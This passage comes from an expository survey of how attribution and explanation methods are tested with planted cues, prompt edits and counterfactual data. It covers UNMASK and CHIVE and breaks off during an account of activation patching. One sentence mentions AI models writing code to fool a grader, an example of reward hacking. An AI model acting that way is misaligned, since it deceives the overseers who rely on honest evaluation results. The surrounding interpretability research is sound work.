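If r is 0.8, a network that recognises the original classes perfectly but ignores the watermark will be right 80% of the time. If r is 0.2, it can give the opposite answer and again be right 80% of the time. If r is 0.5, the original image doesn't help predict the new label, so a network that ignores the watermark can be right at most 50% of the time.

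A network could exceed the ceiling by luck, but it is unlikely to exceed it by much. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, a network that ignores the cue has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy and about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of reaching 95%. Even with r = 0.8, its chance of reaching 95% is about one in a billion.

### Absence is evidence too

Zhou and colleagues score an explanation by the share of its attribution that falls in a region F:

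$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. If the cue is the only useful information and the network is nearly perfect, they expect a share close to 100%. A map of random scores would get a share equal to the region's fraction of the image, so a larger region gets a higher share by chance.

The region has to include every place where the cue could appear, even in images without it. If only positive images have a watermark, the network can recognise a negative image by the empty corner where the watermark would be. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. A correct explanation of a negative image would then highlight the blank top edge, and a test that accepted only the bottom watermark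 would wrongly reject it.

Methods that remove parts of the input have particular difficulty when a model relies on the absence of a cue. Covering a watermark can change the output, but if the image has no watermark, the perturbation would have to add one to have an effect. A method like LIME has no way to determine what to add.

### The image experiment

Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, a convolutional image network, each on one pair of species. They set r to 0.5 and added one of five artefacts to the positive images: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. They tested explanations on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

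The comparison covered plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients. None of them consistently put nearly all its attribution on the region where the cue could appear. GradientSHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%, so GradientSHAP closed about half the gap between chance and a perfect score. Both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods fell short, but LIME was the only purely perturbation-based method tested.

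The results also varied with the artefact. Methods usually detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. A network must have relied more on the cue as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP's share for watermarks rose consistently. Making the artefacts more visible also had a consistent effect only for SHAP on watermarks.

High accuracy alone doesn't justify expecting the cue to receive nearly 100% of the attribution. Suppose a network's score is 10c + 3b, where c is the cue, b is an irrelevant feature, and each is either 1 or −1. The sign of the score always matches the cue, so accuracy is 100%. But b still changes the size of the score, so gradient times input and occlusion with a zero reference both correctly give the cue only 10/13, or 77%, of the attribution. Zhou and colleagues want explanations to show what makes the network accurate, which may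 not include everything that affects its output. Some of the 31% missing from the cue's share under SHAP could therefore reflect real influence from the rest of the image. Such influence would not easily explain why most methods failed to track the cue as accuracy rose.

### When the original features still help

If r is above 0.5, the network can use both the cue and the original features, so the cue's correct share may be below 100%. Zhou and colleagues calculate a minimum for this share using Shapley values, with the cue region and the rest of the image as the two players and accuracy as the payoff.

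Take r = 0.8 and a perfect network. Its accuracy is 0.5 with neither source of information, 1 with the cue alone and 1 with both. With only the rest of the image, it is at most 0.8. At that maximum, adding the cue first raises accuracy by 0.5 and adding it second raises accuracy by 0.2, so the cue's Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The rest of the image adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.15. The cue's share is then

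$$\frac{0.35}{0.35 + 0.15} = 0.70 = 1.5 - r$$

A network that made less use of the original features would have a higher share, so 70% is the minimum.

Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as expected. Plain gradients followed the predicted range only on images that contained the watermark, and for the other artefacts no method showed the expected pattern. These results are weaker evidence against the methods than those of the first experiment, because the bound divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while each map explains one output.

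### Attention misses decisive words

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network that reads text in both directions and combines the words using attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of the attention weight over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

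In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. When this was the second half, the decisive articles received 12.0% of the attention weight on average and the irrelevant ones received 12.6%. One likely reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. The weight on "beer" can then carry information about the "the" in front of it, so it is a poor score for "beer" itself.

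### Did earlier benchmarks make the cue necessary?

Earlier benchmarks planted cues without reassigning labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. Their network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when the images contained no animal, so they treated the background as the correct explanation.

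Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on images showing only the animals. The background was sufficient for a correct answer but not necessary, so a map that highlights the dog might be right. As with ROAR, the shape of the hole left by cutting out the dog can also reveal the correct answer.

The way Adebayo and colleagues scored the maps is also a problem. They compared maps from 15 methods with two masks, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. The first mask gave all the weight to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second mask weighted the background by the attribution map for the background alone, and every method scored at least 0.78. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, rose from 0.075 to 0.98. The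 second score probably depends more on whether a method gives similar maps with and without the animal than on whether those maps are correct.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly. They therefore claimed only that a good explanation should give the object a higher score for the object network than for the scene network.

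Yang and Kim also trained scene classifiers on images in which every picture of one or more scenes contained a dog. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always rely on the scene alone, and that removing the dog creates unfamiliar images. Consistent with the first point, the first classifier still recognised most forests without the dog. But the objection is less serious here than for the bird-and-dog benchmark, because Yang and Kim need to show only that the dog matters more to one network than to another.

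### Shortcuts in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues in text while keeping the original task useful. They enlarged three ordinary datasets by 20% with examples containing special tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the "context" version, the token did so only if a second token was also present, and in the "order" version, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

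They checked that the networks used these shortcuts. On test examples where only the shortcut predicted the label, networks trained with it scored at least 99.7%, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. They then measured precision, the fraction of an explanation's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They used the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others.

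The table gives their results for short film reviews. LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and BERT is a transformer from 2018.

| Method | LSTM: single, context, order | BERT: single, context, order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients (unknown-word or mask token as reference) | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 |
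| LIME (3,000 perturbations) | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 |

The length of the gradient found the planted tokens nearly perfectly on BERT, even though it measures sensitivity and has no sign. On the LSTM, it found the single token but only about half the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. LIME was never the best method for BERT's shortcuts, but its results varied less between the two networks.

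Each method's settings also affected its results. For BERT, averaging a word's slopes instead of taking the length of the vector they form cut precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative slopes cancelled out. Increasing LIME's perturbations from 100 to 1,000 improved its results, especially on long texts, but a further increase to 3,000 added little. These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

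### Cues that the user does not know about

The researchers in these tests knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations for users who don't know the cue in advance. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as the cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class associated with that cue.

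When an image contained a tag that the network used, the gradient-based maps highlighted the tag. They often highlighted tags that the network ignored, too. The table shows how closely the maps for dog photographs matched a map that highlighted only the tag.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
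| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A person looking at one of these maps could hardly tell whether the network used the tag. The gaps were mostly larger for hand X-rays. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.67 when the network used the tag and 0.46 when it did not. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3 to a network that relied on a planted cue, whether or not they had been warned about such cues. Only the group that had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty network. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

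This result counts against using gradients for discovery. A map can't highlight the tag if the image doesn't contain it, and when the tag is present, the map may highlight it even if the model doesn't rely on it. Adding the tag to images and counting how many predictions change shows much more clearly whether the model relies on it, but someone must first think of the tag. The map comparisons covered only gradient-based methods, so they do not show that perturbation would be better at finding unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues.

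### Setting the network's weights by hand

Even when a planted cue determines the label perfectly, the network may use only part of it. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that treated every object as relevant would have penalised an explanation that correctly highlighted only those objects.

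Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and reports which of several colours covers the most pixels. Its units for recognising a colour (R, G, B) compute

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where r, g and b are the pixel's colour values, and I_R(r) is 1 if r equals R and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every coloured pixel matters equally and the background does not matter.

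Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test when the reference was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same to a person. The true background colour made the test easier, because pixels that equal their reference always score zero, so neither method could highlight the background by mistake.

LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into regions. LIME passed comfortably with SAM, a modern segmentation model, but failed with an older algorithm. It barely passed with Quickshift, which Zhou and colleagues used. Some of LIME's poor performance on planted artefacts may therefore be due to how the image was divided and not to perturbation itself.

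Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the removal tests from the previous section. They made a second version that behaves unpredictably when the input contains an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might. They then compared each test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking based on the known answer.

| Test | Rank correlation, predictable network | Rank correlation, unpredictable network |
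|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made all three tests less accurate, and insertion became almost useless. However, a colour counter is much simpler than most trained networks, and the study did not include transformers. Testing on the colour counter can show that a method goes wrong, but a method that passes may still do badly on other networks.

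### Tests on newer networks

Most of the results so far come from older models (ResNet-34, LSTMs and BERT) and may not hold for newer ones. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on ordinary photographs across eight convolutional and transformer networks, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. The study did not include planted cues, so it cannot show which methods would find one.

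In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark for class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes used the same range of backgrounds, so a network that ignored the shape would average only about 17% accuracy. Two convolutional networks, a transformer, and the more recent convolutional design ConvNeXt all reached about 99%.

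This shows that the networks used the shapes, but not that they used every pixel in them. A network might recognise a square from one corner. A map of that corner would then be correct but would score poorly against the whole square.

Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes mainly to judge tests of explanations. Average Drop, a popular test, keeps the highlighted parts of an image and measures how far the network's confidence falls. It agreed least with the known shapes, and it gives a perfect score to a map that highlights the whole image. The team's own test, ARCC, agreed best. It combines ROAD with measures of how compact and stable a map is. On a second benchmark, made of artificial birds, ARCC did no better than ROAD alone.

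In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended the approach behind the bird benchmark to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They report significant limitations in nine widely used methods. They define the correct score for each part as the change in output when that part alone is removed, measured on synthetic data where removal leaves no artefacts. This solves the problem of unnatural inputs, but it builds one definition of importance into the benchmark. Redundant parts get a "correct" score of zero, and an occlusion method that removes the same parts and uses the same replacement would score perfectly by definition.

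### From planted cues to natural ones

A planted cue is usually unrelated to everything else in the input, unlike many natural cues. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many benchmarks avoid realistic correlations between relevant and irrelevant features. In real data, such correlations can produce suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label on their own but help the model remove noise from another feature.

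For example, suppose x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal that determines the label and n is unrelated noise, such as lighting. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If s = 1 and n = 0.4, the output is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 1.4, so x₂ affects the output even though it is unrelated to the label.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats attribution to suppressors as a serious flaw, because a user may conclude that x₂ is related to the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method that reduces such attributions on a synthetic benchmark. Reducing them helps someone studying the data, such as a scientist looking for signs of a disease. But for someone who wants to know what the model uses, a score of zero for x₂ would be a false negative. Benchmark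 designers therefore have to specify whether explanations should identify features related to the label or features the model uses before they can count an attribution as wrong.

An explanation method can find one planted cue reliably and still do poorly on another. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, gradient times input found every one-token shortcut on the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the shortcut needed a second token. A natural cue could differ from a planted one by much more than one token.

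Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a network, investigators train a similar one that must use a known cue and check whether the explanation finds it. This trial is most informative if the cue resembles the kind the investigator is worried about and the two networks have the same architecture. For tags on X-rays, this means training one more image classifier. Repeating the original training of a large language model would be far too expensive, so a realistic trial would involve fine-tuning an existing model on altered data. The fine-tuned model might use the planted cue differently from how the original uses cues it learned during its main training.

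## Does an explanation found on a few inputs hold across a whole dataset?

An attribution method explains one output at a time. In Section 1, integrated gradients highlighted the name "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions, but a few questions are not enough to tell whether the network responds to that name everywhere, to names in general, or only in those questions. An experimenter can test this by making the same edit to many examples and measuring how the outputs change. The weights stay fixed, unlike in the retraining experiments of Section 5, so the result applies to the original model.

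### Three claims that need different edits

Suppose a gradient ranks "astonishing" highest in "a work of astonishing delicacy and force". Someone could conclude that the word mattered in this review, that it matters wherever it occurs, or that the classifier scores reviews higher when they express surprise in any words.

| Claim | Edit that tests it | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Astonishing" mattered here | Change "astonishing" to "great" in this review | One |
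| "Astonishing" matters wherever it occurs | Make the same change in other reviews that contain the word | Many |
| Surprise matters in any wording | Remove surprise from reviews that express it in different ways | Many, with several wordings |

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. In Hechtlinger's classifier, "ape" had the largest gradient in "ape was outstanding", probably because of the words next to it. Even if deleting "ape" changed the classifier's output for that review, we would not expect the word to matter in other reviews.

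The claim about surprise is the hardest to test because nobody can list every way of expressing surprise. An experimenter has to sample some wordings, then test both removing the surprise and rewording the text while keeping it. If the classifier relies on surprise, removing it from "it took my breath away" should change the output, while changing "astonishing" to "startling" should have little effect. If only the word "astonishing" affects the output, the claim is false.

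Averaging a word's gradient scores over a dataset does not replace these experiments. If saturation hides the word's effect in most reviews, the average will hide it too.

### Designing the test

A dataset-wide test has five steps:

1. Use one set of examples to form the hypothesis, and write down the exact edit.
2. Apply that edit to a separate, held-out set.
3. Apply a sham edit of the same size to the same held-out examples, changing something that should not matter if the hypothesis is right.
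4. Check that neither edit changes the correct label.
5. Report the average effect of each edit with a confidence interval.

The held-out set is necessary because a hypothesis usually fits the examples that suggested it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) similarly distinguishes, for language models, between exploratory prompting, which looks for new behaviour, and prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to confirm a hypothesis.

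The sham edit shows how often the model changes its answer after any edit of that size. The correct label must stay the same for a changed answer to show that the model relies on something it should ignore. Changing "astonishing" to "tedious", for example, would turn praise into criticism, so even a perfect classifier would change its answer.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter suspects that a film classifier treats a famous director's name as praise, and collects 500 held-out reviews that mention the director. The real edit replaces the name with an unknown director's. The sham edit replaces a minor character's name with another name of similar length.

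After the real edit, 60 verdicts change from positive to negative, 10 change from negative to positive and 430 stay the same. Let dᵢ be 1 if review i changes from positive to negative, −1 if it changes the other way and 0 if it stays the same. The average effect and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{60 - 10}{500} = 0.10, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{d^2} - \bar d^{\,2}}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.14 - 0.01}{500}} \approx 0.0161$$

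where the average of d² is 70/500 = 0.14, because every changed verdict contributes 1 whatever its direction. The 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0161, or 6.8 to 13.2 percentage points.

| Edit | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Net effect | 95% interval | All changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name | 60 | 10 | 10.0 points | 6.8 to 13.2 | 14.0% |
| Sham | 14 | 12 | 0.4 points | −1.6 to 2.4 | 5.2% |

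The director's name lowers the share of positive verdicts by 9.6 points more than the sham edit does. If the two effects are independent, the interval for this difference is about 5.9 to 13.3 points. Since both edits use the same reviews, a more exact calculation would subtract the two effects review by review.

This calculation is more precise than comparing two separate groups because it compares each review with its own edited version. Suppose 300 of the 500 reviews got a positive verdict before the edit, so 250 did after it. If those figures came from two different groups of 500 reviews, the interval would be 3.9 to 16.1 points, almost twice as wide.

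The net effect can hide changes in opposite directions. If the edit had changed 60 verdicts each way, the net effect would be zero even though the name mattered in at least some reviews. Comparing the total share of changed verdicts with the sham's 5.2% would reveal this. Effects too small to change the label don't show up in the verdicts, so it is better to record the probabilities as well.

The result supports a claim about this director's name across many reviews. It does not show that the name matters in every review, because most verdicts stayed the same. It also does not show that the classifier favours famous directors in general. Testing that would require other famous names, and descriptions without a name, such as "the Oscar-winning director". If many of the reviews are about the same few films, the interval is too narrow, because those reviews are not independent.

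### Earlier tests changed the correct answer

Dataset-wide editing of this kind grew out of experiments that deliberately changed the correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to revise negative film reviews to make them positive, and positive ones to make them negative. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Kaushik and colleagues call training data with these revised reviews added "counterfactually augmented data", but the revised reviews can also be used to test an existing model.

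Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 original film reviews. It scored 80% on other original reviews but only 51% on reviews that workers had revised to change the verdict, where guessing would score 50%. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. The linear classifier had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre when they changed the verdict, so a revised review could be positive and still contain "horror".

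Gardner, Basmova and colleagues recommend in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) that dataset creators make similar edits to their own test examples. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one example, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. For instance, a sentence that correctly describes two dogs facing each other becomes false if "two" changes to "three" or "dogs" changes to "cats". A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every variation right. If it has an independent 90% chance of getting each variation right, it will be consistent on about 66% (0.9⁴) of sets with four variations.

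Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. They advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because the edits could then become tailored to that model's mistakes.

Contrast sets can show that a model fails, but passing one doesn't prove that the model has learned the right rule, since no set contains every variation. They also usually don't show why a model failed. If a classifier still labels a review negative after a worker has edited it to be positive, the reason could be the genre, the length or a missed joke. To test whether genre is the cause, an experimenter would change the genre and keep the review's verdict the same.

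### UNMASK: finding and testing shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in a dataset but have nothing to do with the task. The main experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. Given two sentences, both models predict whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither.

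Ravuru and Srivastava gave the language model GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and had it propose surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One line checks whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". Of the 625 proposed patterns, 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that were associated with a label in 70% of the data and again in the held-out 30%, then selected ten.

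An association in the data does not show that a model uses the pattern. GPT-4o therefore edited examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the edited sentences without seeing the original label. For each edit that passed both checks, Ravuru and Srivastava measured

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited}) - p(y \mid \text{original})$$

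where y is the label associated with the pattern. They counted a pattern as used if the average probability fell by more than 3 points and a paired test gave a p-value below 0.01. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Average change for BERT (points) | Edited pairs | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
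| More than half the words shared | Entailment | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and each model used the same patterns in all three training runs. Both models learned from the same data, so studying the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

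The only pattern that neither model "used" was also the most strongly associated with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that models don't necessarily use a pattern that is strongly associated with a label. But the average change for BERT was −7.4 points, close to the −7.9 for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −17 to 2 points, so the experiment cannot distinguish between no effect and an effect as large as any in the table.

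Edits that change the correct label could also explain part of the measured effects. A person checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from the sentence task and 50 from a dataset of toxic comments. The correct label stayed the same in 45 of the sentence edits and 49 of the comment edits. If 10% of the sentence edits changed the label and BERT predicted the new label with near certainty each time, the average probability of the original label would fall by almost 10 points without any shortcut. The contribution is probably smaller, because the five failures were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely". Mislabelled edits should also have affected RoBERTa, which saw the same edits, but its probabilities hardly changed for three patterns.

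Ravuru and Srivastava did not report a sham edit. One would be especially useful for the patterns about shared words, because cutting the overlap to two words can require rewriting most of a sentence. A good sham edit would change just as much text but leave the shared words in place.

Several patterns often occur in the same example, and GPT-4o removed them together, so part of the effect measured for one pattern may come from another. On the toxic comments, all ten patterns passed when GPT-4o could remove several at once. When it had to leave the others in place, interjections no longer passed for BERT.

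On film reviews, the search found words strongly associated with the verdict, such as "superb" and "stupid". None of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed, and the average changes were below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right result, because sentiment words are part of the task and not a shortcut. However, the edits had to remove "superb" and keep the review positive, so the edited review contained other praise. As with the redundant words in Section 2, a classifier could use "superb" and still give the same answer without it, so the test shows only that BERT does not depend on these words alone.

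### CHIVE: explaining a chatbot's unexpected behaviour

UNMASK can only find patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes most features of a conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a more flexible system called CHIVE. It uses language models to find unexpected behaviour in another model, the target, and to explain that behaviour by editing prompts.

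CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out behaviour that seems unexpected and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question then stays fixed, so nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit the results. Next, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the question for every response.

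Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. In the main dataset, the judge and the investigator were both Claude Opus 4.6, called separately, so the judge could miss some of the same errors as the investigator. The measured effect of each edit does not depend on the judge's score. A complete investigation costs about two dollars.

In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The agent tried different names for the two inputs, which doesn't change how the function works.

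| Names of the two inputs | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

These results support the claim that names suggesting upper and lower limits cause Gemma to make errors, even when the names are not "max" and "min". The effect mostly depends on having both names, like the conjunction in Section 2. Replacing only "max" lowered the error rate by 70 points and replacing only "min" lowered it by 80, but replacing both lowered it by just 83.

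All seven rows come from one prompt, though. CHIVE tested several wordings of the concept here, but only on that example. With 30 responses per row, we can be confident that the names matter in this program, but more responses would not show whether they matter in other programs. To test that, we would need to rename the inputs of many held-out functions and measure the average effect.

Edits can also identify causes that are not words. The model Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning it cited the show's popularity. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced this to 4 of 30. An attribution map could have highlighted the show's name without revealing that its position was the main cause.

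### Can other tools predict what an edit will do?

Karvonen and colleagues used the completed experiments to test three interpretability tools. A language model read a conversation and a description of an edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 points. In some versions, the language model could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

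An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table shows how often each version gave a higher probability to an edit with a large effect than to one with little or no effect, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
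|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them much worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 3 of the 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

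None of these tools is a gradient attribution method, so the results do not show whether gradients would have helped. Gradients describe how the output changes, which is closer to the question here than a description of activations. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that change the prompt or the activations, because those methods could run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

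Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution about the negative result. Anyone who can run the target model can make the edit and see what happens, so predicting its effect is only a stand-in for cases where no clean edit exists. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict. In a summary on Anthropic's website, they add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic often uses these tools to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Such behaviour may have clearer internal representations. The researchers still recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

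CHIVE and UNMASK also suggest that discovery may not need gradients, since in both systems a language model proposes the causes after reading examples. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, and a language model may miss causes that people would not think of either. But these guesses take little computation and do not require access to the target model's weights.

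### Edits that change more than intended

An edit usually changes several properties of a text. Replacing a famous director's name with an unknown one also replaces common words with rare ones, and may change the number of tokens or the director's apparent gender. Rewriting a prompt to remove flattery can shorten it and make its tone colder. A language model that makes the edit may also correct the user's spelling. Any of these side effects, rather than the intended change, could cause a change in the output.

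One of CHIVE's two checks for this problem uses a language model that isn't shown the result. The model compares the original and edited prompts, describes the difference and flags edits that changed several things. This check removed about 10% of the remaining claims. The follow-up study *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used similar blind descriptions when it ran CHIVE on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

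In the second check, an agent makes a new version of the edit from its description and reruns the experiment. An effect that came from an accidental choice of words will probably disappear. About 90% of the claims passed.

Edits can also leave recognisable traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised film reviews from original ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each group contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so BERT could not have told them apart by sentiment alone. The revisions must have shared some other property, such as a style of writing, and a model could respond to that property instead of to the intended change.

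Length and fluency are easier to measure. An experimenter can count the words in each text and use another language model to calculate how probable the text is, since awkward sentences tend to have low probabilities. If the real edits shorten the texts by ten words on average and the sham edits do not, the experimenter needs new sham edits that do.

Using several versions of each edit also helps. When two workers revised the same film review, the words they changed overlapped by only about 25%, so there is rarely a single obvious way to make an edit. If one version has a large effect and another has none, the effect is probably due to the specific wording of the first.

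An experimenter can also make the opposite edit. If removing flattery makes a model agree with users less often, adding flattery to neutral prompts should make it agree more often. Any awkward phrasing introduced by the edits would probably change how often the model agrees in the same direction both times.

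## How well does a gradient screen followed by exact checks work inside a network?

Editing a prompt shows what a model responds to, but not which parts of the network produce the response. To find those parts, researchers change numbers inside the network while it runs. A large model computes millions or billions of these numbers for a single prompt, so they often score all of them with a gradient and test only the highest-scoring ones. On a small model, they can test every component, which shows how many important ones the gradient missed.

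### Activation patching and attribution patching

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a group of neurons that works on each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that passes from layer to layer. An activation is the value of one of these parts at one token.

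Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
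2. Run it on the second prompt as far as the chosen component.
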